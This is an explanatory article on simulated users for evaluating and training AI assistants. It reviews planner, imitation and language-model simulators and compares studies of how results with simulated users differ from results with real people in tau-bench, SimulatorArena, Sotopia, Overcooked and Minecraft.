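Only the differences between values matter, so we can subtract 6 from each. At β = 1 the weights are e^0 = 1, e^(−1) = 0.37 and e^(−4) = 0.02, so the first action has a probability of 1 / 1.39 = 72%. At β = 0.2, the simulated Dana accepts the wrong day one time in five. The same assistant, if it guesses and relies on the user to correct it, would do well with Dana at β = 1 and much worse at β = 0.2.

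The planner outputs an action, not a sentence, so designers who want it to produce language must add another component, such as the language model in CLIPS. The planner also doesn't model why people make mistakes. In the formula, mistakes are random, and worse ones are rarer. A real Dana might accept Friday because she is skimming her messages on a train, and she would then probably miss the next mistake too, however serious.

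### A model that imitates recorded people

Researchers can use behaviour cloning instead of specifying values. They record people doing a task and train a neural network to predict what each person did next. The network takes in the situation, the goal and sometimes the history, and gives a probability for every possible action. The simulator then draws an action from those probabilities. The network learns people's habits and hesitations from the recordings, so nobody has to think of them in advance.

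The network has no examples of how to recover from situations that the recorded people never got into. Suppose it has a 2% chance at each step of doing something no person would do. Its chance of getting through 50 steps without doing so is 0.98^50 ≈ 36%, and after the first such step, further errors become more likely.

Simulated users built from recordings also leave out people who behave differently from those recorded. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) checked this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. For each game, the researchers calculated one player's share of the onions put in the pot and of the dishes delivered. Models trained on human games did not cover all the ways people divided the work. The paper concludes that tests with such models can't give a comprehensive comparison of methods.

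### A language model with a hidden task sheet

Conversation has too many possible actions for designers to list and value one by one, so most simulated users for chat assistants are language models that developers prompt to play a person. In the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, the model receives a written instruction with the customer's goal and then talks to the assistant. An invented sheet for an airline customer might read:

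> You are Dana. Your flight to Lisbon is on 3 May and you want to leave on 5 May instead. You will pay a change fee of up to $50. If it costs more, keep the old flight. You don't have your booking number, but you know the email address you used.

The simulated customer writes ordinary messages based on this sheet. The assistant sees the messages, the company's policy and the results from its tools, but not the sheet. Most earlier benchmarks for tool-using assistants supplied all the information at the start, so they couldn't test whether an assistant finds out what the customer wants.

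In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has its own tools for controlling part of the simulated world, and the assistant has to explain how to use them, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark. *MUA-RL* (2025) counts 114 such tasks in tau2-bench, the successor that Im used. These tasks resemble real technical support, where only the customer can look at the phone and change its settings.

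A task sheet makes the customer unusually sure of what it wants. Real travellers may discover their limit only when they see the fee, or forget that they have a dentist's appointment on 5 May. The sheet may also leave out something the conversation needs. Dana's sheet doesn't specify whether she would take a free flight on 4 May, so if the assistant offers one, the language model has to improvise. Two runs of the same task could then end with different but reasonable bookings, only one of which the benchmark accepts. *J-tau* reports that, even after revisions, tau-bench contains tasks that are impossible or have no single correct result.

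### Profiles and real user messages

The sheet describes what the customer wants but includes little about how the customer writes. Without further guidance, a language model playing a user tends to write long, polite messages that explain its reasoning. *SimulatorArena* attributes this to the model's training as an assistant rather than a user.

The remedy there is a detailed profile that GPT-4o extracts from a real person's conversation. For mathematics tutoring, the profile lists the concepts the problem requires and rates the person's knowledge of each on four levels, from "knows well" to "not introduced". For writing tasks, it lists preferences such as tone and how to sign off an email. Both kinds also describe the person's message style. To find useful style attributes, the researchers showed GPT-4o pairs of real and simulated conversations and asked how they differed. The final lists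 had 29 attributes for tutoring and 28 for writing, including grammar, the thoroughness of answers and how often the person asks for clarification. Some versions also specified a range for message length.

Profiles brought the simulated users' ratings of assistants closer to those of real users. Interaction style helped most in tutoring, while the full profile worked best for writing. The simulators still had trouble reproducing some habits, such as making grammar mistakes and writing formulas without mathematical markup.

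The model can also learn to write like a user from real messages. Researchers fine-tune a language model (train it further) on recorded chatbot conversations to produce the person's side. Given a goal and the conversation so far, it writes the next user message. Such a model is more likely to be vague or to hold back information. It can write as an impatient or confused person would, but it has no deadline and nothing to lose if the answer is wrong. It also reflects whoever was using those chatbots when researchers collected the data.

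### When the assistant learns the goal

All these simulated users need a goal that the assistant can't read directly. To define the test, designers also have to decide how much the simulated user volunteers and how it responds to the assistant's questions.

Suppose a task has three requirements, and the simulated user mentions each one unprompted with probability p, independently of the others. One assistant never asks questions and succeeds only if the user mentions all three. Another asks about all three and always succeeds. At p = 0.9, the first assistant succeeds in 0.9³ = 73% of tasks, 27 percentage points behind the second. At p = 0.5, it succeeds in 12.5%, and the gap is 87.5 points. A developer could therefore greatly change how much asking questions appears to help by changing p.

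If the simulated user withholds a necessary fact even when asked, an assistant can do well only by luck. If it makes up an answer, it may add a requirement the scorer doesn't know about, as happened in the browser tasks of Li and colleagues. Designers can reduce the problem by telling the simulator to say "I don't mind" about anything the sheet doesn't cover.

The simulated user should not know anything a real user couldn't know, such as the assistant's private reasoning, the contents of a company's internal database or the benchmark's answer key. With the answer key, a simulated customer could steer an assistant towards the expected result.

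Goals and profiles taken from a real conversation can reveal things to the simulated user too early. Suppose someone asks for a poem, reads it and only then decides that it should be shorter. A summary of the whole conversation might give the goal as "get a short poem", and a simulated user with that summary could ask for a short poem in its first message. Similarly, a student's profile might list a concept as well understood because the tutor explained it halfway through. Extracting the goal from the opening messages would avoid this, but would miss wishes that the person had from the start and mentioned late. Researchers could instead attach a time to each item and give it to the simulated user only at that stage.

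### One writer for both sides

Some researchers generate a whole conversation with a single language model that knows both parties' secrets. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares this shortcut with conversations between separate models. It uses Sotopia, a collection of 90 social situations for pairs drawn from 40 characters. Each character has private facts and a private goal. For example, a buyer wants to pay $80 for a chair, and the seller is asking $100.

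In the script condition, one model received all the information and wrote the whole conversation at once. In the agents condition, two models took turns, and each received only its own character's information. The mindreaders condition also used two models, but each received the other character's goal and secrets too. The researchers ran 450 conversations per condition with GPT-3.5 and another 450 with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

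The script and mindreaders conditions both scored significantly higher than the agents condition overall. In one cooperative task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation in the scripts and 39% of the way through with separate agents. A character in a script might ask a stranger straight away "do you know Jacob?", and Jacob would turn out to be the mutual friend, which the writer knew but the character had no way to know.

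When one model wrote both sides of a bargaining conversation, 94% of the conversations ended in a deal, compared with 30% when separate agents talked to each other. Knowing the other side's secrets doesn't fully explain the difference, because separate agents that were given those secrets still did significantly worse than the single model. A model that writes both sides also controls whether the other person gives in, and GPT-3.5 and Mixtral apparently tended to write stories in which everyone agrees.

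No people bargained in the study, so the 30% doesn't measure how often people would reach a deal, and it may well be too low. The separate agents were wordy and repetitive, and human evaluators found the scripts more natural. Both models are also old. The comparison shows the direction in which a writer who knows everything distorts a conversation, but not how much separate agents differ from real people.

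Zhou and colleagues then tested what a model learns from such scripts. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations from new situations, training it to play characters in social situations rather than to be an assistant. They then had it play one character at a time, without access to the other's secrets. The rate of deals rose from 30% to 93%, and the conversations became as natural as the scripts. But the model barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to name someone immediately, as the characters in the scripts did, but without the other character's secrets it was only guessing. In one conversation, it asked about a Chris, was told that the other character didn't know him, and moved on to a Demetrius.

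The same could happen to an assistant. If one model writes both Dana's side and the assistant's, the assistant may propose Monday before she has mentioned it, and a model trained on such conversations would learn to propose days without asking. Researchers can look for this leak by searching the assistant's messages for facts from the task sheet that had not yet appeared in the conversation or a tool result. Zhou and colleagues also recommend publishing a "simulation card" that states, among other things, who had access to what. They had to read the code of one well-known simulation study to find this information because it wasn't in the paper.

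### Copies and people in a shared kitchen

Separate prompts stop one party from reading the other's secrets, but two programs can still coordinate unusually well because they trained together. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Two copies in a kitchen might both learn to walk clockwise round the counter and never collide. If 40% of people walk the other way, the agent would block them, and its training would not have revealed the problem.

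*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) compared agents in an environment based on Overcooked. Some agents trained through self-play and others in populations of agents. A third group was designed to play with a simple model trained to imitate recorded human games. The first two groups did very well when paired with agents like themselves, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than the third group.

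That comparison favours the agents designed for the human model, because the same model was their partner in the test. The researchers therefore also had the agents play with real people, and found the same pattern, but weaker. So training with an imperfect imitation of people can help an agent work with real people, but testing it with the same imitation can exaggerate how much.

Carroll and colleagues also tried a planning program instead of a trained agent. Taking the human into account helped this planner only when it had the exact model that controlled its partner. The benefit appeared to come from adapting to what the partner was doing, which is difficult for a planner whose model predicts the wrong behaviour.

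### Choosing a simulated builder in Minecraft

Overcooked has one obvious goal, and both players know it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that had to infer a hidden goal, and compared several ways to simulate the person it would help. In a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, the human sees the plan of a house as a transparent overlay and the assistant doesn't. They share a reward, which rises by 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and falls by 1 point for each mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant can't go through a list, as CLIPS did with four gems, and has to infer from the human's actions what the next part of the house will look like.

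The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. From these recordings they trained imitation models. They also built two planners that learned to build by trial and error and never saw a human game. One of these used a method that approximates the noisy-planner formula. Finally, they tried piKL, a method that starts from the imitation model's probabilities and searches ahead for actions that also make progress. In idealised form, it chooses actions according to

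P(a) ∝ P_imitation(a) × e^(βV(a)).

An action is therefore likely if people tend to take it and it helps to finish the house.

The table shows how well four of the eight models predicted the actions of people building alone, and how much of a house each model completed by itself. Cross entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower is better.

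| Simulated builder | Cross entropy | Built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy planner | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Planner with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitation model gave people's actual moves a typical probability of e^(−1.89) = 15%, and the AlphaZero planner gave them about 0.1%. The planners also built about three times as much as people in the first three minutes. The imitation model predicted single moves best but fell far behind people over a whole session, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. Adding search made its predictions slightly worse but brought its pace close to people's.

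It also mattered whether the recorded people had help. An imitation model trained only on people building alone predicted people with an assistant less well (cross entropy 2.15) than the model trained on all the sessions did (1.99). People with an assistant behave a little differently, for instance because they can leave part of the work to it, and a simulator built from solitary users will miss this.

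The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated builders and tested it with all the others. The piKL builders seemed to produce the best assistants overall, so the researchers used the one based on all the recordings for the rest of the work. Working with that builder, the assistant completed 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 245 to 179. A rival assistant trained to imitate the human helper completed only 3% and reduced the number to 241. The first assistant had also trained with this builder, which could inflate its results.

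Real people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were in random order: one alone, one with the imitation-trained assistant, one with the AssistanceZero assistant, and one with an expert human assistant. Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale.

| Assistant | Mean rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
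| Trained by imitation | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

These ratings come from the people who received the help and knew the plan of the house. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if the assistant had built the walls too high and the participant removed one block, it removed others.

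A rating of 3.1 would be hard to interpret without the expert's 4.0 for comparison. But one person played the expert throughout, so the 4.0 describes that person's help, not human help in general. The study confirms that training with the piKL builder can produce an assistant that people find useful. Because every participant tried the same AssistanceZero assistant, the study doesn't show that the piKL builder was a better choice than plain imitation. That conclusion rests on tests with other simulated builders.

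### Training chat assistants with different simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending their method to chat assistants by prompting a language model to act as the human, possibly after fine-tuning it on real conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much that fine-tuning matters. They trained several copies of the same small assistant, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and changed only the simulated user each copy practised with.

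Every simulated user was based on the same larger Qwen2.5 model. One version followed a prompt to play a person with a given goal. A second began each conversation with a real user's opening message and wrote the user's later messages. A third added a persona, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers. The fourth was fine-tuned on user messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots.

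Conversations lasted up to five exchanges. The simulated user knew the goal, but the assistant didn't. Two LLM judges, who were also given the goal, then scored the whole conversation, and the assistant was trained to raise those scores.

The researchers compared the trained assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations not in the training data. Each assistant wrote the next reply, and three different LLM judges checked it against a list of requirements for that conversation. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained assistant won against the original, accounting for ties. The last two columns give average scores out of 100 in new simulated conversations.

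| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original assistant | Score with the plain role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-play after a real opening | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-play with a persona | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

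The first column of numbers favours the fine-tuned user for training. The other two columns also bear on testing. When tested with the plain role-playing user, the four trained assistants score within about a point of each other, so a developer who tested only with that user would see no reason to prefer one. Their scores are almost ten points apart with the fine-tuned user. A cooperative simulated user can hide differences between assistants because it rarely creates the situations where those differences matter.

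The fine-tuned user was trained on conversations from the same collection as WildBench, so both comparisons might favour the assistant that trained with it. Suh and colleagues addressed part of this concern with a second simulated user, fine-tuned on conversations from a different period and with different assistants. With this second user, the assistant trained with the first user scored 82.8 and the runner-up 76.8.

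They also recruited 283 people, each of whom chose a writing task, such as a blog post about taking up a language as an adult. Participants first answered questions about the task, such as who would read the post, to make it more like their own. Then they wrote with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time.

| Comparison | Wins for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
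|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play vs original | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned vs original | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned vs plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

After practising with the role-playing user, the assistant scored 20 points higher with that same user, but people had no detectable preference for it over the original assistant. Practising with the fine-tuned user produced a moderate improvement that people did notice. Those who preferred this assistant often called its replies personal and natural, while some who didn't found them too long.

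The study's participants never used the assistants trained with a real opening message or a persona, so the claim that real user messages are better than the best role-play depends on the automatic tests. Writing was also a favourable subject for the fine-tuned user. Its advantage over plain role-play on WildBench was largest for open-ended work such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference for mathematics or programming. Each conversation also continued from whichever reply the participant had picked, so later turns compared the assistants on a shared conversation rather than on one that each had handled alone.

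Using a larger model as the simulated user helped more when the model was fine-tuned on real messages than when it role-played a persona. Replacing the role-playing model with a newer one of 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original from 61.3% to 63.3%, which could be chance. Among the fine-tuned users, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised it from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model playing a person writes more fluently but not more like a person, whereas a larger model that learns from real messages can imitate them more closely.

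Even the fine-tuned simulated user was trained only on people's responses to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As training changes the assistant, its replies may become unlike any that those people saw, and the simulated user's training data would then contain no relevant examples. Suh and colleagues propose starting practice conversations from real ones and keeping them short, or retraining the simulated user on new human data as the assistant changes.

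## Do tests with simulated users give the same results as tests with people?

Whether simulated users can replace people depends on what the test is for. A company deciding whether its assistant is ready for customers needs an accurate success rate, which simulated customers could provide even if they wrote nothing like real ones. A developer choosing between two versions only needs to know which is better, and simulated customers could show that even if they made every assistant's score ten points too high. Realistic conversations matter most to someone who wants to read them to learn why the assistant fails.

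### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced the simulated customer in tau-bench with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, who worked from the benchmark's task sheets and talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, for 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same assistant. Four of these models had been fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human.

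The researchers summarise the resemblance in a User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100. Four scores describe behaviour: communication style, how much information customers give and when, how they handle uncertainty and clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each combines several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a measure is M for the simulated customers and H for people, its score is

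100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a score of 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (15.3 + 49.0) = 48. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages and GPT-4o in 1.0%, for a score of 7.

The fifth score compares the assistant's success rates with simulated customers and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. They call this average the expected calibration error. An error of 10 percentage points gives a score of 90. The sixth score compares the ratings that people and the model gave to the same conversations.

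| Score | Groups of people compared with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, and its greatest weakness was style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person, but its success rates matched people's as closely as one group of people matched another. GPT-5.1 had the best score of any model for reacting to errors (88.1), but its calibration error was 17.2 points, one of the larger ones. So a developer can't infer from realistic behaviour that the success rate will be right, or the reverse.

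The index also misses some differences between people because it compares averages over all customers. A simulator could score perfectly on politeness by making every customer slightly polite, although some real people always say please and others never do. The index measures behaviour using word lists and text patterns. The score for reacting to errors, for example, counts words such as "unacceptable" or "instead" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the assistant has made a mistake.

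More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an index of 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash had 74.7. One printed example suggests why a capable model might do badly. A participant who wanted to return an air purifier was asked for a name and postcode, gave only those, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote polished sentences with all the context and finished in three.

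### Higher success rates with simulated customers

The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and its highest rate was 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer details early and stay cooperative after mistakes. The assistant succeeded less often with all four specialist models than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models having trouble following the task sheet, so a simulator that makes the test harder isn't necessarily more realistic.

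The people in the study were also playing customers, working from a sheet, and none of them would miss a flight or lose money if the assistant made a mistake. Someone with a real booking might check the result more carefully or lose patience sooner.

The researchers also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which the participant seemed to have played the part or answered the survey carelessly. One researcher checked this filter by labelling 51 conversations. The filter kept 34 of the 40 that the researcher approved and 2 of the 11 rejected. A company can't filter out customers who misread a message or give up halfway, so the assistant might succeed less often with them than with the participants whose conversations passed the filter.

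A second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. GPT-4o was both the assistant and the main simulated customer. The researchers ran each retail task in tau-bench five times, then chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of these tasks with the same assistant. The nine participant groups, defined by country, age and dialect, had about 40 people each, except for one group of 22.

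The way the researchers chose the tasks makes the assistant's average success rate with simulated customers exactly 50%. With the American participants it was 45.2%. Within each level of difficulty, the gap was larger, averaging 15.1 points. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The underestimate on the hardest tasks offset much of the overestimate on the moderate ones, so the overall averages differed by only about five points.

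Some of the underestimate on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. If the assistant succeeds at a task one time in five with the simulated customer, there is a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance that it fails all five runs and the task is recorded as having 0% success. If the researchers ran the task again, even with the same simulator, the assistant would sometimes succeed. This doesn't explain the underestimate on the moderate tasks. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average success rate across all 115 retail tasks was 67.8%, so on repeated runs the rate for tasks at the 60% level would be more likely to rise towards that average than to fall to 39%.

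Seshadri and colleagues also kept the assistant fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. The assistant's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers publish scores from different simulators, a difference of nearly nine points may therefore come entirely from the simulators.

Results can differ much more between simulated users. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that watch what a user sees and guide the user through tasks such as cooking in a simulated kitchen. A small assistant based on Qwen3.5-4B completed 33.3% of a set of cooking tasks in time when Gemini 3.7 Flash played the user, and 64.4% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. These figures come from separate experiments, so other details may have contributed to the difference.

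### How far the two tau-bench studies agree

Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and that the assistant's average results were usually better with them than with people. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people.

The studies seem to disagree about the length of simulated users' messages. Zhou and colleagues found simulated customers too wordy, while Seshadri and colleagues found that their simulator averaged 13.4 words per turn, close to the 12 to 13 words of American participants. Both findings could be right, because a person who alternates between one-word answers and 25-word messages has the same average as a simulator that always writes 13 words. The one-word answers are harder for an assistant to understand.

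A simulator's accuracy also varied between the studies. With GPT-4o as the customer, the calibration error was 9.6 points in the larger study, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people, but 15.1 points in the smaller one. The studies used different assistants, tasks and methods of assigning difficulty. Zhou and colleagues based a task's difficulty on the average over all their simulators, which makes the estimate less sensitive to a few unlucky runs. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator accurate in one test will be accurate in another.

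The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because both use tau-bench and Zhou and colleagues adapted their calibration measure from the one used by Seshadri and colleagues. Each study also tested people with only one assistant, so the results can show that a success rate measured with simulated customers is wrong, but not whether simulated customers would rank several assistants in the right order.

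### Which people does the simulator resemble?

Seshadri and colleagues compared one simulated customer with several groups of people. Two of the groups were American. People in one said they spoke mostly Standard American English, and people in the other said they spoke mostly African American Vernacular English.

| Group | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
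| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, whose success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries weren't significant.

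The simulated customer had the same 50% average for everyone, so a test with it alone would not have shown that the assistant served one American group worse. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because all the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black. Small groups also show some calibration error by chance, even with a perfect simulator, so the difference between the two larger groups (11.7 and 20.3) is better evidence than any difference between groups of 40.

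Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than conversations with simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people. A developer who reads only simulated conversations will see many cases where the assistant made a mistake despite clear instructions. Making the assistant better at following clear instructions wouldn't fix the more common problem in conversations with people, where the user misunderstood the task, left something out or followed only part of it.

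### Asking a simulator to behave more like a person

If simulated customers are too polite and reveal too much, a different prompt might help. Zhou and colleagues tested one with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Usual prompt | Revised prompt |
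|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The revised prompt brought politeness and the timing of information closer to people's. But the simulated customer became too uncertain, and it showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration. The success rates also moved further from those with people. This was a small test of one prompt and one model, and the researchers don't conclude that prompting can never work. But it does show that correcting the visible faults can make the success rates less accurate, so a developer who does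 this should measure them again.

Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling the simulated customer to use polite words at most once or twice in a conversation, and also got mixed results. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The assistant's success rate also changed enough to move 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level.

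In another version, the prompt gave the customer a name and a city typical of a country. This lowered the error by 7.9 points for India, made almost no difference for Nigeria, and raised it by 8.6 points for Kenya. A name and a city apparently don't give a language model enough information about how people there would use the assistant.

### Simulated ratings and simulated reliance

Simulated users may also be asked to rate the assistant. In the tau-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had already rated. It gave higher ratings than people did for the experience and slightly lower ones for whether the assistant had completed the task. On a three-point scale for how human the assistant felt, its ratings were 1.11 points higher on average, or 55% of the scale's range. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the range, or about 0.7 points on a scale from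 1 to 5.

The benchmark's results also often differed from people's ratings, so they can't replace them. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failed. In a third of those it marked as passed, they thought the assistant had failed or only partly succeeded. Participants couldn't inspect the database, so they may have missed some errors. The benchmark accepts only one final state, so it may reject a solution that would have suited the customer. The figures of 63.6% and 77.8% are both based on the benchmark's results, so they can be compared with each other, but neither measures satisfaction.

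People also have to decide whether to trust an assistant. In an earlier study called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI system's answer, which sounded certain, fairly sure or unsure. They could rely on the answer or look it up themselves. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave the same 90 questions to language models and compared the models' choices with the published human rates. The table shows how often people and two of the models relied on the answer.

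| Subject and wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics, certain | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Law, certain | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| College mathematics, unsure | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Law, unsure | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Mistral Small came closest to the human rates in the main comparison, but its average error over the 15 combinations of subject and wording was still 22.5 points. It also predicted differences in reliance between subjects poorly, with an average error of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming that subject makes no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that a second human study of the same size would have an error of about 3.5 points.

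Despite these errors, the models ranked the 15 combinations quite well, with a rank correlation with people of 0.84 for Mistral Small and 0.87 for Qwen 72B. Most of this correlation comes from an easy distinction: both people and models rely more on answers that sound certain. A rule that ignores the subject and uses only the average rate at which people relied on each wording reaches 0.94. A model can therefore have a high rank correlation and still fail to predict the differences a researcher wants to study.

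Giving the models personas improved one result and worsened another, much as the revised prompts did in tau-bench. For the small model Phi 3.5 mini, the average error in the reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but the error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

The original study didn't publish individual choices or which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings in their replication. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and more capable models might do better.

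### Does the best assistant still come first?

To rank assistants correctly, a simulator doesn't need the right success rates. If assistant A succeeds with people at a rate H_A and the simulator adds an error b_A, the simulated rate is H_A + b_A. The difference between two assistants then becomes

(H_A − H_B) + (b_A − b_B).

If the errors are equal, they cancel. The ranking is at risk when the simulator favours one assistant more than the other, as in these invented figures:

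| | With people | Same error for both | Different errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that asks for missing details | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Assistant that guesses them | 60% | 72% | 76% |

The last column is a realistic danger, because a simulated customer who volunteers every detail mainly helps the assistant that doesn't ask.

The most favourable evidence on rankings comes from *SimulatorArena*, which collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing tasks. Simulated users then attempted the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants in these new conversations from 1 to 10. To compare these ratings with people's, *SimulatorArena* averaged the ratings for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels in mathematics and for each of three document types in writing. This gave 27 points of comparison for each kind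 of task.

With a simple prompt that told the model to think before writing, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding user profiles raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human tutoring conversation and $6.50 for a writing one.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from the LLM judge. When GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, its ratings of the interaction correlated with the participants' own at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. Replacing the participants with simulated users lowered the correlation only to 0.77 in tutoring, but to 0.70 in writing.

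These correlations describe averages, and individual ratings vary much more. Among 34 pairs of people who worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, 85.3% gave different ratings and 55.9% differed by more than one point. No simulator could predict all of those ratings from the problem and the assistant alone.

The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulated users were supposed to reproduce, so the results don't show how well a simulator would work for people whose conversations hadn't been recorded. For writing, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak Phi-3 models. Much of the ranking was therefore among assistants that people could hardly tell apart.

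The researchers then used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, including several that weren't in the human study. In tutoring, GPT-5 scored 8.89, GPT-4.1 scored 8.87 and GPT-4o scored 8.84. A correlation of 0.77 over averages is reasonable support for separating these three from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 6.48, but not for ranking the three against each other.

*Interactive Visual Gym* also included a human study in which 45 participants worked with three anonymous assistants in the simulated kitchen and ranked them. Zheng and colleagues compared these rankings with their automatic score for interaction quality, which two LLM judges base on the conversation and the true state of the kitchen. When two assistants were compared, the one with the higher score was also the one the participant ranked higher 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If every participant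 ranked all three assistants, that is 106 of 135 comparisons.

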